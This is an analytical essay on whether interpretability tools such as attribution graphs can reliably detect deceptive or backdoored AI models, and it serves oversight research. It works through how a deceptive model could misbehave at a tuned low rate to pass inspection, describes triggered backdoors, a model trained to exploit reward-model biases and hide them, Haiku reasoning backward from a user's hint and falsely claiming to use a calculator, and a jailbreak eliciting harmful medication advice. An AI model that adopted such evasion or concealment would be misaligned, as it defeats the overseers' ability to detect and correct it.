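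With inactive features, the difficulty is instead knowing which ones to examine. Calculating what suppresses a particular feature is easy, since its inputs add up in the same way as an active feature's, but a single run gives no reason to pick that feature out of millions. Explaining why the model didn't refuse requires comparing the run with one in which it did, and someone has to provide that other run or already know which features to check. Lorsa doesn't change this. The chess study, for example, measures an edge as a proportion of the later feature's original activation, so the measure is undefined when that activation is zero.

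Better searches should find more of the features that are nearly active, but they will help less with a feature that is far from active on every prompt the overseer has. For the model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, nobody can write the second prompt of the pair, because the factors are unknown. A transcoder trained on ordinary text might not even have a feature for the misbehaviour, because nothing in that text would have triggered it.

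## From one explained prompt to every possible input

Even if better tools removed every error node and fully explained attention, an attribution graph would still describe only one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues want to describe a model through features and connections that hold on every input, but acknowledge that their graphs are only "locally valid". An overseer has to judge how the model will behave on millions of prompts that nobody has traced.

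### What ten thousand clean cases are worth

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger uses a simple probability model to estimate how much we learn from a record with no failures. Suppose the AI model has the same unknown probability *p* of behaving acceptably in every case, and no case affects any other (the cases are independent and identically distributed). Before seeing any cases, we treat all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). We then observe *n* cases, all acceptable, and ask how likely the AI model is to fail at least once in the next *m*.

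The clean cases make high values of *p* more plausible. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of *p* becomes (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next *m* cases are all acceptable is pᵐ, averaged over this density:

∫ pᵐ · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

P(at least one failure) = m / (n + m + 1)

Hubinger meant *n* to count training steps, but the same calculation works for inspected prompts. If an overseer inspects 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong, and the model then handles 1,000,000 more, the chance of at least one failure is 1,000,000 / 1,010,001, or about 99%. The clean record suggests a failure rate of only about 1 in 10,000, but at that rate a million prompts would include about 100 failures. To bring the chance of any failure down to 1%, the overseer would need about 99 million clean prompts.

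Hubinger also considers a model that does serious harm only if it fails several times. This condition makes serious harm much less likely when the overseer has inspected as many cases as the model will handle in deployment, since the chance of ten or more failures is then only about 0.1%. But if the overseer has inspected 10,000 cases and the model will handle a million, that chance is still about 90%.

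These figures depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives essentially no weight to the possibility that the model never fails. If we instead assign that possibility a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over all values of *p*, the chance of a failure in the next million cases, after the same 10,000 clean ones, is about 0.01% rather than 99%. So 99% isn't an estimate of any real model's risk. Two overseers with the same clean record could reach opposite conclusions because they started from different priors, and more clean cases would settle their disagreement only slowly. Knowledge of how the model works could give them a better reason to choose one prior over the other.

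The calculation also treats all cases as alike, but researchers mostly trace short, simple prompts, while users send long documents and attempted jailbreaks. Failures can also cluster, because thousands of people may try a jailbreak soon after someone publishes it. And the calculation depends on inspection revealing every failure, though researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their graphs.

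The assumption fails completely if a model behaves differently in deployment. Hubinger's examples of possible triggers for such a change include the factors of RSA-2048 and the date. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date will pass every inspection before then, and increasing *n* won't help the overseer predict its behavior afterward.

A deceptive model that can't tell inspection from deployment could still misbehave at random, rarely enough to escape notice. In Hubinger's version, the model succeeds if it misbehaves at least once during deployment. If one failure under inspection would stop its release, its best strategy is to behave well on each case with probability *p*, where pᵐ = n / (n + m) for n inspected cases and m deployed ones. With 10,000 inspected cases and a million deployed ones, it would misbehave about once in 217,000 cases. It would have a 95% chance of passing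 every inspection and, once released, a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

People trust long addition on numbers they have never tried because they understand the procedure. An overseer who understood a model's mechanisms could likewise draw conclusions about prompts that nobody had traced. The transcoder offers a possible way to do this, because its encoders and decoders stay the same from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use them to calculate a virtual weight between any two features *s* and *t*:

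V(s→t) = [ Σ_ℓ W_dec,s(ℓ) ] · W_enc,t

Here W_dec,s(ℓ) is the pattern that feature *s* writes to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the pattern that feature *t* detects in the residual stream. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the last layer before *t*. If *s* writes to three layers before *t*, and the dot products of these patterns with the encoder of *t* are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the virtual weight is 0.6. On a prompt where *s* has an activation of 6, it adds 3.6 to the preactivation of *t*. The activation may differ on another prompt, but the weight is still 0.6.

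This covers only the direct route, in which *s* and *t* are active at the same token position. The edges in an attribution graph also include signals that attention heads carry from other positions, and how much they carry depends on the prompt's attention patterns. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for every head, but they would then need to know when each head attends to what, and the weights would still omit signals that pass through several heads in a row.

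### Interference and the co-activation correction

Virtual weights are hard to read even for direct routes. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

The likely reason is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and almost any two features in different layers have some weight between them. Haiku's 30 million features make about 450 trillion pairs. Many of the weights between them have no effect because the two features are never active together.

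To see how common this is, the researchers sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. The researchers treat this result as suggestive, since the sample may have missed the tokens on which those connections matter.

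Their correction, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E stands for the average over a large sample of tokens, and a(s) and a(t) are the activations of *s* and *t*. Suppose *t* is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 2, and *s* is active at strength 3 on half of those tokens. The numerator is 0.005 × 3 × 2 = 0.03 and the denominator is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so TWERA is 1.5 times the virtual weight. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is zero, even if the virtual weight is large.

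With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. They included another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, both of which already ranked highly on the raw weights. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top because their features were so often active together. So two features can have a high TWERA because they tend to occur together, even if one hardly affects the other.

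TWERA also detects almost no inhibition. If *s* suppresses *t* so well that the two are never active together, their TWERA is zero, as if they had no connection. It could miss mechanisms like the known-name features that switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues note that this is the global version of the problem that inactive features cause on a single prompt.

A large weight that goes unused on 150 million tokens may be interference, or it may belong to a mechanism that only rare inputs trigger. TWERA gives both a score of zero. An overseer would want global weights mainly to learn about inputs missing from the sample, but TWERA removes the connections that matter only on those inputs.

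### Ten thousand additions

Researchers can also reduce interference by studying a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 10,000 sums they had used to check their feature labels. They kept only features active on at least ten of these prompts, which left 2,931 for 18L, and looked at the raw virtual weights between them.

Most of the connections were now easy to interpret. Some features respond to one of the two numbers, for example to any number ending in 6. These feed into lookup features, which respond to a combination of last digits, such as a 6 and a 9. The lookup features feed into sum features, so a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". These connections generalize the graph for 36 + 59 to the whole domain.

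The researchers can also explain why the model needs the lookup step. A feature's preactivation is a sum of contributions from its inputs, so if the inputs represent the two numbers separately, each number makes its own contribution. Write h(1, 4) for the preactivation on 1 + 4. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can recognise every sum of 5 in one step, and an intermediate step is unavoidable. An overseer needs conclusions of this kind, which follow from a model's structure and hold even for sums that nobody has run.

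However, addition suits this approach unusually well because researchers can list every problem in the domain. For harmful requests, they would have to work from a sample. If they kept only the features active on that sample, they would again lose the features that matter only for requests outside it.

Ameisen and colleagues had some success with refusals. They found that the global inputs to Haiku's "harmful request" features came from features for many specific kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues think this general category formed from concepts the model had already learned, during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is useful evidence that Haiku has a general mechanism for recognising harm. An overseer would also need to know which kinds of harm are missing from the list and how the features work together. Ameisen and colleagues suspect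 that broad labels such as "harmful request" group together features that do different jobs at different depths of the model. They generally found global connections difficult to understand, and attribute this to interference and the missing attention routes.

### Why features don't carry over between prompts

Without using global weights, a researcher can check whether a mechanism generalises by tracing several prompts and looking for the same features in each graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature was active on only some of the prompts.

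This is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would expect a single general feature. Each narrow feature may still have a sensible meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover, so a feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

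Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism without sharing a single feature, so Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they find a lower bound. Making mechanisms look less general than they are has some advantages for an overseer. But an overseer who finds a worrying mechanism on one prompt can't search for it elsewhere just by looking for the same features.

Grouping features by hand solves the problem for one graph but not across prompts, because a group made from the features active on one prompt may leave out features that do the same job on another. The splitting was worse in larger transcoders, whose "during" features were less general. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but would capture less of the computation, so errors would make up more of each graph. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchy of broad and narrow features, and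 they point to early work on autoencoders with such a hierarchy.

### What it costs to trace more prompts

Without reliable global weights, an overseer has to trace many prompts instead, which first requires training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, while training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800. The larger model has about four and a half times as many parameters, but its transcoder needs 18 times as much compute because it has more features, trains on more text and has to cover more and wider layers.

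Haiku's transcoder had six times as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B and trained on more than five times as much text. Even for a model with Gemma 2 9B's dimensions, those increases would raise the compute needed about 32-fold, to more than 120,000 H100 hours. A large company could afford this once for each model. It would be harder to afford under Hubinger's plan to inspect a model repeatedly during training, since the transcoder might need at least some retraining each time the model changed.

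Storage can also be a constraint. Draye and colleagues trained their transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. The model's recorded activity on that text would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4.

Once the transcoder exists, the main requirement is expert time. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Experiments to check that picture take longer. At one to two hours each, 10,000 graphs would take one person five to ten years of full-time work, and the 99 million from the earlier calculation would take 50,000 to 100,000 years.

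### Letting software read the graphs

Several groups have tried to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. Birardi and Paulo released their method, probe prompting, in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts involved, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature is most active on these prompts. It labelled one feature "say capital" because, on these prompts, the feature was active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital". On the Dallas prompt, the same feature was most active on "is", so a person might have taken it for a detector of that word. Fixed rules sort the features into four roles, and the software groups features that have the same role and name.

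On Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. This simplified graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human version. But the human version contained only 21 features, which probably explains much of the difference.

A fairer comparison used the groups to change the model's answers. Starting from a prompt about each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic Texas groups, 38 with the human ones, and six with about 100 features chosen purely by their influence in the graph. The labels therefore identify something that influence alone doesn't. The method also takes only 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU. But the tests cover only one small model and two-step factual questions, where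 the success rate ranged from 19% to 78% depending on the subject. The rules also depend on a list of English function words and don't transfer cleanly to French.

*ADAG* (from researchers at Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce) automates the whole process and works across a set of related prompts. It uses the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, instead of a transcoder. For each neuron, it measures how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from the description alone.

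For eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas prompt, predictions from automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input profiles, compared with 0.78 for predictions from a human expert's descriptions. For output profiles, the averages were 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts.

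*ADAG* also studied a safety-relevant prompt that other researchers had found. In it, a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The software analysed about 150 rewordings of this prompt and sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. On the basic prompt, Llama gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" instead raised it to 90%. Both effects are large, though 21% of the altered answers were incoherent in the first case and 13% in the second.

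This comes closer to what an overseer needs than a graph of one prompt, because it identifies causes that operate across a family of prompts. But someone had to find the jailbreak first, and at least one label was misleading. Switching off the group labeled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, although the label suggests that this should make such advice more common. The label fitted the data it came from, because the group contributed more on rewordings that produced less harmful advice. Only the intervention showed that the group's effect was the opposite of what the label implied, and an overseer with millions of graphs would have to rely on most labels without such a check.

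Labeling graphs is now cheap. At Patel and colleagues' price of 5 to 60 cents per graph, an overseer could label 99 million for about $5 million to $60 million, not counting the cost of computing the graphs or testing the results.

A cheap annotator still has to decide what to leave out. Patel and colleagues instruct theirs to drop any group with no clear connection to the prompt or the predicted answer, which makes the graphs much easier to read. But a hidden motive might have no such connection. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that grade its answers, and to conceal that it does so. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. On a question about the weather, an annotator with Patel's instruction could easily discard that feature as irrelevant. An overseer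 could remove the instruction, but many harmless features are also active in every conversation, and the annotator would have to pick out the one that mattered.

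## What it is worth when an inspection finds nothing

The best evidence so far that attribution graphs can expose something a model is hiding comes from the case with the feature that an annotator might throw away. But the researchers in that case knew what the model was hiding, and an overseer usually won't. If an overseer traces hundreds of prompts and sees nothing wrong, how much safer they should consider the model depends on how likely the inspection was to find a problem if one existed. Nobody seems to have measured that for attribution graphs.

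### A model with a hidden goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its goal is to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Because of these biases, reward models sometimes give a higher score for something that doesn't make the answer better. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of these biases, then trained it to exploit some of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked.

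The model also began to exploit biases that it had only read about. According to the documents, reward models prefer poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Nobody trained the model to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as its training on the other biases continued. This suggests that the model learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than a collection of separate habits.

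Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, and one of the features represented the biases. On ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the invented study or its findings. The researchers then tested it on 100 short questions and statements in two formats. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a user's messages to an assistant, but on only one when they were plain text. That one was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases is about poems. The transcoder had never trained on conversations, so it can't have learned this pattern from its own training data. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain prompts.

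The graphs connected these features to what the model wrote. When a user asked for a one-line poem, the bias features and some poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. In another conversation, the model listed some law schools and then changed the subject. Across 50 samples, it urged the user to call 911 in 42% and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced those rates to 6% and 0%.

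When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly. Most of the support came from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, which seem to have become directly linked to chocolate during training. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal did matter. But an overseer who looked only for a hidden goal could miss direct links like these, which accounted for much of the behaviour.

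These experiments are good evidence that the goal influences the model's answers, but they don't show that anyone could have discovered it with graphs alone. Lindsey and several of his co-authors had also worked on the paper that introduced the model, so they knew the goal and which behaviours to trace. The transcoder was trained on data that included the invented documents, which made it easier for the transcoder to learn a bias feature and for the researchers to name that feature. A goal that arose by accident would probably have no documents describing it.

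### An answer worked out backwards

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be the ones they used. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. When the prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.

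The graph showed that Haiku worked backward from the user's 4, although its written steps put the cosine first and the multiplication second. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5, and these promoted the 8 in "0.8". Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer in the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the hint.

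This is a success because the written reasoning misrepresented what the model did and the graph exposed it. But an overseer who already suspected the model of copying the user could have found strong evidence without a graph, by changing the hint in an ordinary test. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and acknowledge that they began with a clear guess about the result. They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

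In a version of the problem without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They added that it might still be doing some calculation they couldn't see, such as favouring certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. An overseer who finds no sign of deception in a graph has to make the same kind of inference, but with much more depending on whether it is right.

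### The argument from silence

Written out, the overseer's reasoning goes like this:

1. The inspection found no dangerous computation in the model.
2. If the model contained any, the inspection would probably have found it.
3. The model is therefore probably safe.

An inspection that finds nothing can be good evidence that a model has no problem, which is part of the appeal of looking inside models. Amodei points out that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trying prompts, so finding none may just mean they haven't tried the right one. If they could see inside the model well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A clean inspection would then be worth much more than a clean set of tests, but only if the inspection would have found a problem had there been one.

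Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. If *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the share of dangerous models that the method detects, the probability of danger after a clean result is

P(dangerous | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A method that detects a quarter of the dangerous ones misses 75. All 900 safe models also pass, so 75 of the 975 models with a clean result are dangerous, or about 7.7%.

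| Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | All models that pass | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 975 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is inspected. A method that catches half of all dangerous models would help a great deal with finding problems, but finding nothing would be a weak reason to release the model, because the risk would only fall to about 5%. An overseer who won't tolerate a risk above 0.1% needs a method that detects at least 99.1% of dangerous models, and an even better one if they think the initial risk is higher.

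False alarms weaken a clean result further. If the method flagged a quarter of safe models as well as a quarter of dangerous ones, the risk after a clean result would stay at 10%. Interpretability methods can produce false alarms. Researchers have found highly significant "explanations" of how a language model judges sentiment even when the model's weights were random.

Lindsey and colleagues consider how their method would fare in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They think that finding no problems would probably justify only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous", because there is a significant chance that they would have missed a problem. They may "get lucky" and catch some, but they consider the gaps in their understanding unacceptably large for guaranteeing that a powerful AI system is safe. They hope to close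 those gaps by working on the method's known limitations.

### Why a quarter of prompts isn't a detection rate

The first row of the table uses a quarter as the share of dangerous models whose danger an inspection exposes. This figure is unrelated to the quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, which was judged by whether the researchers learned something interesting.

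The true detection rate could be much higher or much lower than a quarter. Suppose a dangerous computation is active on every prompt, and each graph has an independent 25% chance of exposing it. Tracing ten prompts would then expose it 94% of the time, and tracing twenty would expose it 99.7% of the time. But if the computation is active only on a rare trigger that none of the prompts contain, it won't appear in any of the graphs. The chances also may not be independent. If the transcoder lacks a feature for the computation, every graph will probably miss it.

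To measure a detection rate, researchers would need a large set of models, some with planted dangers and some without. The dangers should include goals that are always active, behaviours with rare triggers, and models trained to conceal what they are doing. Investigators would get a fixed amount of time and number of graphs for each model, without being told which models had planted dangers. The researchers would count the dangers the investigators found and the safe models they flagged, then compare those counts with the results of investigators who had every tool except the graphs.

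This would be expensive. Even if the investigators caught every dangerous model, they would need to test at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that their detection rate is at least 95%, because a method that detects only 95% of dangerous models would catch 59 in a row just under 5% of the time. The result might still not apply to dangers that arise by accident, which could look quite different from those that researchers plant.

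The closest thing to such an experiment used the model that Marks and colleagues built. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective, and three of them worked out what it was. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model. This is much better evidence than the later study of the same model's graphs, because the investigators had to discover the objective themselves. But it involved one model and didn't test attribution graphs. Even treating the teams as a fair sample, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. With no safe model for comparison, the exercise also couldn't measure the rate of false alarms.

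### Would a dangerous goal be easy to find?

An overseer might not need a method that can explain everything, because a dangerous goal should affect much of what a model does and so be active nearly everywhere. The best example is the bias feature, which Lindsey and colleagues expected to be active only when the biases were relevant but found active in every conversation. They suspect that tying the biases to the assistant character was the simplest way for training to produce the behaviour. They suggest that auditors could find a model's most deeply ingrained characteristics by looking for features that are active in conversations but not in other text.

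A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests having a program flag active features that don't fit the model's task, such as features for advanced bioengineering when the model is writing a cake recipe. This seems worth doing, especially because an auditor wouldn't need to guess the model's goal first.

However, unexpected features are often harmless. Haiku used a feature for adding numbers while completing a journal citation, which looked odd until the researchers worked out that it was calculating the year. A program that flagged every unexpected feature would produce many false alarms. A dangerous goal also may not look hostile. An auditor searching for hatred of humans would find none in a model that, as another commenter imagines, confines people for what it believes is their own good.

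An auditor can also be unable to interpret a goal that is active everywhere. The main bias feature was easy to name because of the invented documents. The examples for the other five features were harder to interpret, and the researchers needed other clues to connect those features with the biases. Without the main feature, an auditor might not have understood the other five. If the transcoder had no feature for the goal, the goal would be hidden in the error nodes.

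The argument also doesn't apply to dangers that depend on a trigger, as in the RSA-2048 example. Only the check for the factors has to run all the time, and it may look like ordinary arithmetic. Finding no goals that are active everywhere could therefore be good evidence against that kind of goal but almost no evidence against a danger that depends on a trigger.

### Nanda's case against relying on a clean result

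Nanda doubts that interpretability can give highly reliable safeguards, but he is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned. He thinks a failure to show this "tells us little". To rule out deception, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and he doesn't know whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

Part of the problem is that models seem to contain both clean, readable structure and a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned behaviour. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their explanations against. And a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers' tools can't read them, though Nanda expects this to be harder than faking its answers.

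He objects that people notice the deep flaws in testing and then assume that interpretability has no equally deep ones, but he doesn't conclude that ordinary testing is better. He still wants researchers to develop interpretability, partly because, even without finding every problem, it may be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour that other methods can then check.

One commenter proposes a way around the difficulty of proving that something is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. This is attractive because the overseer would no longer have to interpret the remainder. Running a replacement model without its error corrections is roughly the same approach, and the best replacement model for 18L chose the same token as the original only half the time. Another commenter notes that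 existing explanations cover at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

Nanda also objects that a feature's exact level of activity may carry information missing from its label, so the part researchers think they understand could contain things they don't. He adds that many pieces that make sense separately might combine into something harmful. He thinks a stricter definition of understanding might solve some of these problems, and his main doubt is whether anyone could reach 99.9% in practice.

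Another reply argues that researchers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, and don't need to find every instance. According to this commenter, a fairly capable and nearly aligned model has two rational choices, to help its developers align its successors or to deceive them while pretending to help. But to measure a trend, researchers need a detector that works equally well on each generation of models. If they find half as much deception in a new model, it may deceive half as often or be twice as good at hiding it. More capable models are likely to be better at hiding deception, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

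A commenter who worries about relying on models' answers makes a better case for looking inside them. Developers work hard to make commercial models sound friendly, whereas researchers usually do much less of this with their experimental models. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work well in research and badly on real products, while the internals remain informative. Nanda agrees in principle that the pressure to sound friendly matters. A researcher in AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from misaligned models, replies that the field usually assumes none of these detection methods work and relies on what a model is unable to do.

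One commenter cites a detector of strategic deception from the safety organisation Apollo Research that was right 95–99% of the time. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", but he would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar situations in new generations of models. A probe's accuracy also measures only how often it classifies examples correctly when researchers know the answers. It can't be used as the *d* in the earlier calculation, because it doesn't measure how often an inspection of a whole model would expose a danger that nobody had thought to label.

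### Evidence from internals in developers' assessments

Developers have used internal evidence before releasing models, but mostly to investigate behaviour they already knew about or suspected. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested because they suspected it was distorting the results. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes something similar for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. It summarises part of that model's system card, the report on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model.

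According to the summary, internal representations of avoiding suspicion were active during some of the model's deceptive actions, even when its written reasoning left it unclear whether the model knew what it was doing. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to see what made it act destructively. Pushing it towards peaceful or relaxed emotions reduced how much it deliberated and made destructive actions more common. Pushing it towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. These findings are useful, and the researchers could hardly have made them from the model's answers alone. But explaining a bad action is easier than showing that a model would never take one, because once the action has happened, researchers know where to look.

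On the broader question of whether a model is safe, Anthropic has argued separately that it found no problem and that it would have found one if it existed. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals, and that it couldn't have undermined the assessment, in part because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview likewise examines how well the model can keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down. This is the right way to structure the argument, but an assurance that depends on a model's inability to hide things will weaken as models improve.

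Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on a similar claim. It claims that Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post explaining the argument, calls this the most important claim in the report. Many of the report's other claims depend on it, since they treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none.

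The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from misalignment that depends on context. It considers it very unlikely that severe pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, its training process and its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs are not part of the argument as the blog post describes it. The deliberately misaligned models behaved badly in ways that were far from subtle, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it would notice such behaviour elsewhere. The post calls this inference weak on its own but the combined case reasonable.

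For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic makes largely the same arguments but with less confidence, because the behaviour occurs more rarely. It also argues that current models probably aren't capable enough to carry out all the steps needed for a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. An overseer who searches only for goals that are active everywhere could miss these forms too.

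OpenAI also relies on several kinds of evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people stress-test a model's alignment. None of these requires looking inside the model, although an auditor could.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but establishing how often the company's inspections would miss a problem takes experiments on models.

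Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but kept all their conclusions. They took on the work before Anthropic announced that independent evaluators would get more access to information, and they expect different terms in future. Outside reviewers could judge the value of a clean result much better if they could see how the same inspections performed on models with known problems.
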